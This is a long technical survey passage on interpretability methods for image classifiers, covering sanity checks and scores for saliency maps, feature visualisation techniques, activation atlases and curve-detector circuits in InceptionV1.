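The outline can come from the photograph and the design of the network. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has a single filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. For each pixel, the slope is the sum of the filter weights that cover it, counting only positions where the filter's output is positive. Take an arbitrary filter with the weights −3, 1 and 1, and a row of pixels with a bright bar in the middle:

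```
pixels         10   10   10   90   90   90   10   10   10
filter sums        -10   70  150  -90 -170 -250  -10
gradient map    0   -3   -2    2    1    0    0    0    0
```

The filter sum is positive at only two positions, both at the left edge of the bar, so the map marks that edge even though the filter is untrained. In a larger uniform area, the filter would be active everywhere or nowhere, and every pixel inside would get the same slope. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the same might happen in networks with many convolutional layers.

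Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values can also make the image appear in the heat map. An MNIST digit is bright on a background of zeros, so the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradient is. When the team replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the image still dominated the result. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backpropagation seems to partly reconstruct the input.

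An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced pictures very similar to some of the heat maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in such a heat map could therefore mistake it for evidence that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape.

### Objections to the test

Even a perfect method could appear to fail the randomisation test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so an accurate map of the trained network has to highlight the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit too, in which case accurate maps of the two networks could be similar.

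They designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network would differ from that of an untrained one. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In another, they placed photographs from two groups of ImageNet classes side by side, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from the first group. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps for untrained networks looked different.

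So Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. Its maps may still be uninformative for ordinary photographs, where Yona and Greenfeld accept that they barely change when the network is randomised. They don't dispute that a method must depend on the network, but they argue that this requirement, when properly tested, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a useless method could get an excellent score. SSIM includes the following factor, where cov is the covariance of two patches, var_A and var_B are their variances, and c is a small constant:

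```
(2 × cov + c) / (var_A + var_B + c)
```

Two patches of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is very small. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would therefore appear to respond strongly to randomisation. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, and Binder and colleagues think this partly explains why the gradients score so well.

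They also argue that randomising a network from the top changes less than one might expect. The lower layers still produce strong activations for some regions and weak ones for others, and the strong ones tend to dominate the output of the random layers that follow. By their formula, if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, the probability that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one is at most about 3%. In a ResNet, whose skip connections carry activations past some of the layers, the class scores before and after a layer was randomised were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

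This argument is persuasive for the early steps of the test. It is weaker once every layer is random, because no learned layer remains to preserve anything. Even then, the Guided Backpropagation maps in the 2018 experiments did not change.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show only whether randomisation affects a map. It should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Noise also passes, so passing is not evidence that a map is accurate. Low correlations between maps before and after randomisation show only that the maps depend on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports such correlations for a new vision transformer, but takes them to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

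### Scoring a map by removing pixels

Another approach changes the photograph instead of the trained network. The deletion score removes the pixels ranked highest in the heat map, a few at a time, and averages the probability that the classifier gives to the original class after each step. If the probability of a husky falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the score is 0.25. A lower score is better because it means the classifier needed the pixels that were removed first. A variant called AOPC averages the drops from the original probability instead, here 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, for a score of 0.65. The insertion score starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher average probability is better.

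Deletion and insertion can give the same map very different scores. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky if it can detect either eye, and a map ranks the left eye first and the right eye last. The map scores very well on insertion, because the left eye alone restores the husky's probability, but very badly on deletion, because the right eye keeps the probability high until it is removed at the end.

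Sundararajan and colleagues warned of another problem in 2017. A photograph with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way classified 63.53% correctly. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

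Their solution is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each method and percentage, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

If a method has found the informative pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random, and averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, made the rankings worse. Squaring the credits from the noisy copies before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, did far better than random.

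Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining creates a problem, because the networks that produce the score are not the one that the maps explain. The difference matters in their own test on artificial data, where each example has 16 numbers. Only four carry information about the label, but all 16 share a source of noise. When they removed the uninformative numbers first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while ROAR showed no loss until the informative ones began to go. They count this as a success for ROAR, since the ranking was the worst possible. But a model can use the uninformative numbers to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the others. If the original model did so, it relied on them, and the deletion score was right about that model. *GANMEX* (2020) makes a similar point about images, that ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features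 of a data set than a test of one particular model.

A retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue to the correct class, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If a map picks out a bird precisely, the altered photograph has a bird-shaped hole. The new network might recognise the bird from that shape, in which case the accurate map would get a poor score.

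ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. This is probably because neighbouring pixels are so alike that a network can fill in scattered gaps, but not whole missing patches. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a workshop in 2026) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related score called ROAD.

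These differences are large enough to reverse the ranking of methods. Binder and colleagues tested maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring the 30 highest-ranked regions in each. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the weight test and did no better than random in ROAR, clearly beat both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Blurring keeps a region's colours, so it produces less unusual images than grey or black holes do, but the network had not trained on partly blurred photographs either.

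### An impossibility result

Better experiments may not rescue some of these methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that certain maps cannot reliably tell a user how a network would respond to a change in the image. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. It rests on four assumptions:

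- The method is complete, so the credits add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.
- The pixel can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
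- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour in question near the image with simple straight-line behaviour further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

The tiny network from the start of this section shows how the proof works. Here it is beside two others, each with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Integrated Gradients |
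|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 3 × ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If x rises slightly above 2, the output stays the same in the first network, rises in the second and falls in the third. Integrated Gradients gives x a credit of 1 in all three, because completeness requires the credit to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. Bilodeau and colleagues can likewise construct networks with many input pixels that behave differently near the image, even though Integrated Gradients gives the pixel in question the same credit in each.

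The theorem relates two rates of correct answers, sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a user wants to know whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a reaction when there is one, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none. Both are worst-case values over all the networks allowed. Under the theorem, specificity can be at most 1 minus sensitivity, which is no better than guessing. For example, a user whose rule is sure to catch 90% of the classifiers that react can be sure of clearing at most 10% of those that don't.

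Heat maps might be more reliable for trained networks than for the worst-case networks in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained CNNs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether the credits predicted the direction of the effect, and whether they identified the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, as did the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which the theorem does not cover. However, the experiments tested one pixel at a time, and people usually read a heat map for whole regions, such as the marker on a radiograph. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but these experiments don't show how badly the methods do on them in practice.

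The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes because it measures the slope of the output. It would distinguish all three networks in the table. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question, then running the network repeatedly on altered inputs. This always works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, but it can take a lot of computation. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change to a ten-pixel watermark can alter the output by more than 1%. For a single pixel, their formula gives 92% sensitivity after five runs. Swapping the markers in the COVID-19 study applied the same idea with less computation, because the researchers already knew which change they wanted to test.

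### Disagreement over what to score

In a 2025 review, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that no score for heat maps is an absolute standard. Eshghi and colleagues, who reviewed 57 papers on CAM and methods derived from it in 2026, found that researchers often use different protocols to measure faithfulness, agreement with outlined objects, robustness and human trust. They declined to combine many of the published figures because deletion and localisation scores measure different things.

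Part of the disagreement is about what a map is for, and Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that there is still no consensus on this. Someone who sees a map for a husky may want to know why the classifier chose husky, why it chose husky over a similar breed, or why it recognised a dog at all. Fur texture could be a good answer to the question about breeds but irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. A score that only tracks the probability assigned to husky cannot show which of these questions the map answers.

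Elisha and colleagues propose four new scores for comparisons between classes and for broader groups such as dogs. One score takes a map of what favours, for example, a husky over an Eskimo dog and removes the highlighted pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image. At each step it subtracts the husky's probability from the Eskimo dog's. A high average means that the map found what separates the two breeds. They turn the removed pixels black and do not retrain the network, so Hooker and colleagues' objection to unfamiliar images also applies to these scores. They report the same trends with blur or noise instead of black, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one kind of damage.

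## Images synthesised to show what units of InceptionV1 respond to

Feature visualisation synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, whereas a heat map starts from one photograph. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published such images for every channel of InceptionV1. The images are readable only because of several additions to the basic algorithm, which are also the main reason to doubt the images.

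### Gradient ascent on the pixels

The algorithm holds the weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from random noise, computes the slope of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

```
x_new = x + step × da/dx
```

Here x is the image and a is the activation. One row of the edge filter from the first section has weights −1, 0 and 1. If its three input pixels start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the activation is 0.1. The slopes equal the weights, so a step of 0.5 changes the pixels to −0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and raises the activation to 1.1. Every further step adds 1 to the activation, and the outer two pixels grow in magnitude without limit.

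*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method as "activation maximization". It prevented this growth by rescaling the image after each step to keep the sum of its squared pixel values fixed. In the example, the middle pixel then shrinks towards zero and the outer two approach equal values with opposite signs, so the image becomes a copy of the filter. In later layers, the slopes change as the image changes, so there is no such simple answer and the algorithm has to search.

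Erhan and colleagues used small networks that were not CNNs, trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural scenes only 12 pixels wide. They started the search from nine random images for each unit and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Each pattern mostly activated its own unit and not the others.

The same algorithm can maximise a whole channel, a whole layer or a class score. For classes, *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising the score before softmax, which gave better images than maximising the probability. One possible reason is that a class's probability can rise merely because another class's score falls, as with the husky and the Eskimo dog. But in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note that an image that maximises the raw score for hartebeest is likely to strongly activate the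 output for impala, another antelope, so it may not show what distinguishes a hartebeest.

### Removing the noise

Unmodified gradient ascent produces noise when applied to a large CNN. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune show an image that a network confidently classifies as a bell pepper, although a person sees only fine, brightly coloured speckle.

*Feature Visualization* attributes part of this to layers that skip positions, but says that nobody fully understands the cause. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide, moves two pixels at a time and has weights of 1. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 count twice and the others once, so the slopes for the row are 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. Adding them to the image repeatedly builds up a fine alternating pattern unrelated to peppers.

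Most remedies subtract a penalty, called a regulariser, from the activation:

```
maximise  a(x) - λ × R(x)
```

R is a penalty that measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets its weight. One choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The striped row 10, 90, 10, 90 has a total variation of 240, and the edge 10, 10, 90, 90 has a total variation of 80. If the stripes activate a unit at 300 and the edge at 200, the stripes score higher without the penalty. With λ = 1, the edge scores higher, with 200 − 80 = 120 against 300 − 240 = 60 for the stripes.

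Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect, because the blur weakens fine detail before it can accumulate. But it also weakens genuine edges, so some researchers blur the gradients instead of the image. Fine detail can then still form where the gradients consistently reinforce it.

Another method randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, and may also rotate or rescale it slightly. The alternating slopes then fall on different pixels from step to step. For example, slopes of 1, 2, 1, 2 at one step and 2, 1, 2, 1 at the next add up to 3 at every pixel, so the stripes cancel. A curve or a patch of fur remains because it activates the unit wherever it lies.

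A Fourier parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of single pixels. Photographs contain much more energy in the coarse waves, so the method scales the waves so that a typical photograph has settings of similar size for all of them. If changing a coarse wave's setting affects the image ten times as much as changing a fine wave's, plain gradient ascent changes the coarse wave 100 times as fast when the unit is equally sensitive to both waves. One factor of ten comes from the larger slope with respect to the setting, and the other from the larger effect of changing it. The scaling does not change which image is best, but the search is likely to reach a smoother one first. *Feature Visualization* treats the colour channels in a similar way, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

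Researchers developed these techniques over several years. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) credits a penalty on extreme pixel values to work from 2013, and total variation, blurring and random shifts to separate papers from 2015. One of the 2015 papers, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, combined several new regularisers because earlier images were hard to recognise. For InceptionV1, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined the Fourier parameterisation with shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees, and ran 2,560 steps for each image.

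### From textures to objects

Even a clean image can mislead because it shows only one way to activate the unit. A unit in module 4a of InceptionV1 produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then synthesised several images at once and added a diversity term, which rewards the images for differing from one another:

```
diversity = - sum of cos(G_a, G_b) over all pairs of images a, b
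```

For each image, G is a table of how strongly every pair of channels is active in the same places. Moving the same fur to another corner hardly changes the table, so the images have to differ in content. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The same technique showed that a unit in module 5a responded to several kinds of ball.

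*Feature Visualization* warns that the diversity term may also make unrelated details such as eyes appear, or make the images differ in unnatural ways.

The images agree with the usual account of how CNNs build up features from layer to layer. The first layers respond to edges, and module 3b responds to textures and simple patterns. The images for 4c show eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share, and those for 5b resemble whole classes. In the sandbar example from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, sand and water are separate in 4c but fused into a single image in 5b.

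Some units do not fit this account. One in module 4e is polysemantic, responding to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such cases led Olah and his co-authors to suspect that single units may not be the right things to study. They also visualised random directions (arbitrary mixtures of units) and found many of them interpretable, though at a lower rate than single units. They had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions, and cautioned that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

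### What the regulariser contributes

If the honest answer to "what activates this unit most?" is noise, then a readable image answers a different question. People chose the regularisers because the results looked better to them, so the images may be readable partly because they contain what people expect. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this objection in mathematical form. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the peak of

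```
exp(a(x)) × exp(-λ × R(x))
```

The second factor acts as a prior, an assumption about which images are likely, independent of the unit's response. Both factors shape the image, so a viewer can't tell from the image alone which one produced a smooth outline.

How serious this is depends on the regulariser. A penalty on fine detail contains no information about peppers, so it can hardly be the source of shiny green skin in an image for the bell pepper class. But it can hide patterns that a unit responds to. In the numerical example above, the unit responded more strongly to the stripes than to the edge, and the penalty hid the stripes. A smoothed image is therefore a poor way to find out whether a classifier uses a fine texture that people overlook.

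Learned priors are riskier in this respect. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) searches only among images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, can produce. The results "look almost real". But if that generator has learned to generate candles in dark rooms, the image for the candle class may show a dark room whether or not the classifier responds to darkness. A strong enough prior produces something like the training photographs, which brings back the problem of the dog and the tennis ball.

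Hand-made regularisers also leave it unclear what the network has learned. According to Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, the images for bell pepper often show scattered fragments of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only the local details, or it may have learned the whole shape, and the fragments appear only because adding more skin is an easier way to raise the score. The image looks the same in both cases. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questions whether such images are reliable at all.

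Experiments on real photographs avoid much of this difficulty. If a synthesised image suggests that a classifier responds to an object, researchers can add that object to a photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

### The Activation Atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues did this in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, whose comparison of woks and frying pans appeared in the first section. They visualised combinations of units that occur together in photographs, which avoids both the choice of single units and the choice of random directions. In module 4c, each of the 14 × 14 positions in a photograph yields a list of 512 activations. They built the atlas from these lists:

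1. Run one million random training photographs through InceptionV1 and record the list at one random position in each, avoiding the borders.
2. Lay the lists out on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to place similar lists near one another.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the lists in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average, using random transformations as before.
5. Label each cell with the class it most supports.

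The fourth step needs an objective for a whole list instead of one unit. If v is the average and h is the list that the synthesised image produces, the obvious objective is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Carter and colleagues also multiplied this sum by the cosine of the angle between h and v. Suppose v is (1, 0). On the plain objective, an image with h = (3, 4) scores 3 and one with h = (2.5, 0) scores only 2.5, although most of the first image's activation is in the wrong unit. Multiplying by the cosines, which are 0.6 and 1, changes the scores to 1.8 and 2.5, so the second image now scores higher.

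To choose the label, they multiplied each activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to it and added up the products, which gives a rough estimate of how much the activations raise each class score. This resembles Grad-CAM but doesn't average the gradients over positions. In early layers, the top label is fairly arbitrary.

The atlas of module 4c has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, text, people and fruit. Some cells that show only water support the classes "starfish" or "sea lion". A classifier that treats water as evidence for a sea lion may do badly on a sea lion in a zoo enclosure, but the atlas doesn't measure how large this effect is.

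The appearance of an activation atlas also depends on choices that have little to do with the network. Different UMAP settings give a different layout, and a badly chosen grid can average out an important feature. Features that never occurred in the sampled photographs can't appear. Atlases of two slightly different networks are not comparable, so a developer could not use them to see the effect of a change in training.

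### Baseballs and sharks

For pairs of easily confused classes, Carter and colleagues arranged the activations by how much more they supported one class than the other. In the comparison of the great white shark and the grey whale, one image on the shark's side looked like a baseball. The same activations seemed to respond to the red stitching on a ball and to the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. In the comparison of snorkels and scuba divers, something round and metallic, labelled "steam locomotive", favoured the scuba diver. The researchers suspected that the network used its locomotive features to detect air tanks.

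These images led to predictions that few people would have made from the class names. One was that adding a baseball to the corner of a photograph of a grey whale would make the network more likely to classify the photograph as "great white shark". This happened when the baseball was small, but a larger one changed the top classification to "baseball".

A patch might work on a single photograph by chance, so the researchers tested ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the prediction to the intended class in about two out of five photographs. When the researchers used the most effective patch size and the best of the four corners for each photograph, the rate rose to about half. They also compared the patches with random noise, because any patch covers part of the picture and might change the prediction by hiding evidence for the original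 class.

The first figure is fairer because the second is based on the best of several attempts. Two in five is still a high rate, given that the patch showed an unrelated object in a corner and the classification had to change to one particular class out of 1,000. The patches were ordinary pictures, and the classifier responded to a real baseball as predicted, so the result can't be an artefact of the regulariser.

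The test provides less evidence about how often an atlas is right. Carter and colleagues tested only InceptionV1 and chose the class pairs by hand. They report that many comparisons reveal no such patch, and that some atlas images have no effect when added to a photograph. They expected a more systematic search to be better at finding effective patches. Optimised "adversarial patches" fool classifiers far more reliably.

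It is also unclear how much the pictures contributed. The label on a cell comes from slopes and needs no synthesised image. A list of the activations that favour the shark over the whale, each with the class it supports most, would have included "baseball". The picture helped to explain the link by showing what stitching and teeth have in common, but the patches did not test that explanation. They show only that baseballs push the network towards "great white shark".

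### Later methods

The Fourier method works well on InceptionV1, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that it fails on newer networks, however many random transformations it uses. They averaged the images it produced for 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found far more energy at high spatial frequencies than in real photographs.

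Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, stops the algorithm from changing the amount of fine detail in the image. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural photographs and lets the algorithm change only the phases. Fel and colleagues justify this with experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. MACO also averages the gradients for each pixel over all the optimisation steps, and uses the result to make transparent the parts of the image that have little influence on the unit's response.

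Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of the images MACO made for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of those made by the older method. For another network, leaving out MACO's random crops and noise raised the final image's class score from about 5 to 11.7, but made the images look less like photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realism is not the same as explanation, and that showing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the spectrum of natural images.

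MACO's images still tend to repeat the same fragment many times. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) attribute this to maximisation itself, which rewards every extra copy. VITAL instead makes the activations in the synthesised image follow the same distribution as in real reference photographs. Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 9, 1 and 0 at four positions of a reference photograph, and 9, 8, 9 and 7 in the synthesised image. The method sorts both sets and compares 0, 0, 1, 9 with 7, 8, 9, 9, so it leaves one strong response alone and pushes the other three down. Sorting discards the positions, so only the number of strong and weak responses matters.

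A second fault is that the image can include features that merely accompany the one the unit responds to. Grass often appears behind a bird's beak, so matching all activations would add grass to the image for a beak unit. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit. It gets these estimates from a heat-map method called layer-wise relevance propagation, so the result depends on their accuracy.

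CLIP, a separately trained model that matches pictures with text, picked the correct class for 67% of the images VITAL made for a ResNet-50, compared with 13% for MACO's images and 69% for real photographs. In the same comparison, the ResNet-50 recognised only 29% of the MACO images made for it. This is hard to reconcile with the high rates that Fel and colleagues reported, though the networks and image sizes differed. VITAL's images are easier to name, but the method takes its targets from real photographs, so it loses some of the independence from the data that made synthesis attractive. Görgün and colleagues found that the images for units important for "pineapple" showed groups of fruit. They took this as a sign of overfitting, because many training photographs show pineapples in groups. Some of the fruit could also have come from the reference photographs.

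Zhou and colleagues object to relying on a single best image at all. The peak of a distribution may be nothing like a typical sample from it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet nobody would ever expect to see it. They propose drawing many images from

```
q(x) = p(x) × exp(β × a(x)) / Z
```

where p is the distribution of natural images, β sets how strongly the activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of images activate a feature at 0, 9% at 2 and 1% at 4. With β = 1 their shares become about 43%, 31% and 26%. Strongly activating images become much more common, but the weaker ones remain, and the viewer sees a range. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

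In practice, the method uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, in place of p, and adds the gradient of the activation at each step. Zhou and colleagues tested it on features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, not on InceptionV1. For 100 random features, its images produced activations close to those of MACO's images, and four human raters found them clearer, scoring them 2.9 versus 1.9 for MACO's on a scale from 1 to 4.

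This makes the prior explicit, which is better than hiding it, but the prior is also very strong. The speckle that a CNN classifies as a bell pepper has almost no probability under a model of natural images, so the method would almost never generate it. Zhou and colleagues accept that their images may miss evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural.

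## Curve detectors traced through the weights of InceptionV1

A synthesised image shows what activates a unit, but not how the weights produce that activation. Olah and colleagues at OpenAI therefore began to examine the weights of InceptionV1 directly. Their most thorough work concerns ten units in module 3b that respond to curves. Curve detectors suit this kind of study because most researchers accept that CNNs contain edge detectors, and curve detectors are only slightly more complex. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the input that a person can trace the computation back to the pixels.

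### Three claims about neural networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues based this work on three claims, which they published in *Zoom In* in 2020:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer, often simply a single unit, and people can study and understand it rigorously.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
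3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

They called the claims speculative and deliberately stated them strongly. They were following the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. The first two have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

The support for the first claim comes from thousands of hours researchers spent inspecting units. They found some features they had not expected, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. These detectors seem to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

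Universality has the weakest support. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as InceptionV1, and saw some low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places. They admit this evidence is anecdotal. Units in two networks can respond to the same photographs while detecting different things, such as fur in one network and dogs' bodies in the other. If universality is false, researchers may have to trace the circuits of each important network from scratch.

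### Testing a curve detector

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the units in 3b detect curves:

| Argument | Finding |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images synthesised to activate the units show curves. |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that strongly activate a unit contain curves at its preferred orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted curves. |
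| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate a unit only near its preferred orientation. Straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one unit's activation fades and that of the unit for the next orientation rises. |
| Implementation | The weights leading into the units amount to a method for detecting curves. |
| Use | Later units that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved things. |
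| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand reproduce much of the units' behaviour. |

The team studied one unit, 3b:379 (channel 379 of module 3b), in particular detail. It is active in only 11% of cases across the dataset. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and the probability of an activation falls exponentially with its strength.

One of the researchers took a fixed number of images from each range of activation, over 800 in total. He sorted them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly each image activated the unit. The strongest activations came reliably from curves. But strong activations are so rare that most of the images he would call curves probably activate the unit weakly or not at all. The team did not report what share of all curves the unit detects, because errors in labelling the many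 weakly activating images would dominate the estimate.

They instead calculated how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average activation. Suppose that, out of a hundred images, a unit outputs 900 for one, 100 for nine others and zero for the rest. The first image then supplies half the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the activation of 3b:379.

The other 45% is a problem for the claim that the unit is a pure curve detector. The team attributed it to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. After looking at hundreds of images, the labeller began to see afterimages, which made faint curves hard to judge. When the team visualised which units in the previous layer had driven the response, many images labelled "unrelated" turned out to contain subtle curves. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on visualisations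 of the network to overrule the human labels that were meant to test it. A second labeller who didn't know the hypothesis would have been a better check.

Drawn curves avoid some of these difficulties. Simple drawings of curves raised the activation of 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. This suggests that the unit doesn't just detect clocks, although clocks appear in many of the photographs that activate it most strongly. A value this high is less extreme than it would be for a bell curve, because the unit's activations follow an exponential distribution, which has many more high values. To test whether the unit responds to any shape with the right orientation, the team drew angles and gradually rounded them into curves. The unit's strongest activation increased as the shapes became rounder.

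In the same drawings, a barely visible change in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the unit's activation by several standard deviations. The team found similar fragility in other families of units, as early as the second convolutional layer. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of the unit's general behaviour, but it does not predict the response to every curve.

### How the weights detect a curve

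The units in 3b take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. InceptionV1 connects each early detector to each later one by a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. For a later unit that detects an arch, a simplified version of two such grids might look like this:

```
from early arch detector      from early detector of upside-down arches
 0  0  0  0  0                 0  0  0  0  0
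 0  1  1  1  0                 0 -1 -1 -1  0
 1  0  0  0  1                -1  0  0  0 -1
 0  0  0  0  0                 0  0  0  0  0
 0  0  0  0  0                 0  0  0  0  0
```

The positive weights form an arch. At each point along it, detecting a short piece of curve with roughly the right orientation increases the later unit's activation. Olah and colleagues call these pieces "tangent curves". Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. If an early detector's orientation differs slightly from the later unit's, its weights are often stronger on the side of the arch that it matches better.

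Curve detectors in module 3a respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, which the team calls an echo. The negative weights may also explain why those in 3b have no echo. Suppose an arch activates the early arch detector at 10 and the opposite detector at 3. Each of the five marked positions then contributes 10 − 3 = 7, for a total of 35. With an upside-down arch, the two activations swap, so each marked position that the curve crosses contributes −7. The total is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero.

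The computation starts with edge filters, which feed into line detectors and small curve detectors. These feed into the curve detectors in 3b, whose outputs later units use to detect complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. The weights rotate with each curve detector's preferred orientation, so a researcher who understands one detector largely understands the other nine.

The 5 × 5 grids the team displayed combine two successive sets of weights and ignore a ReLU between them. The team also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

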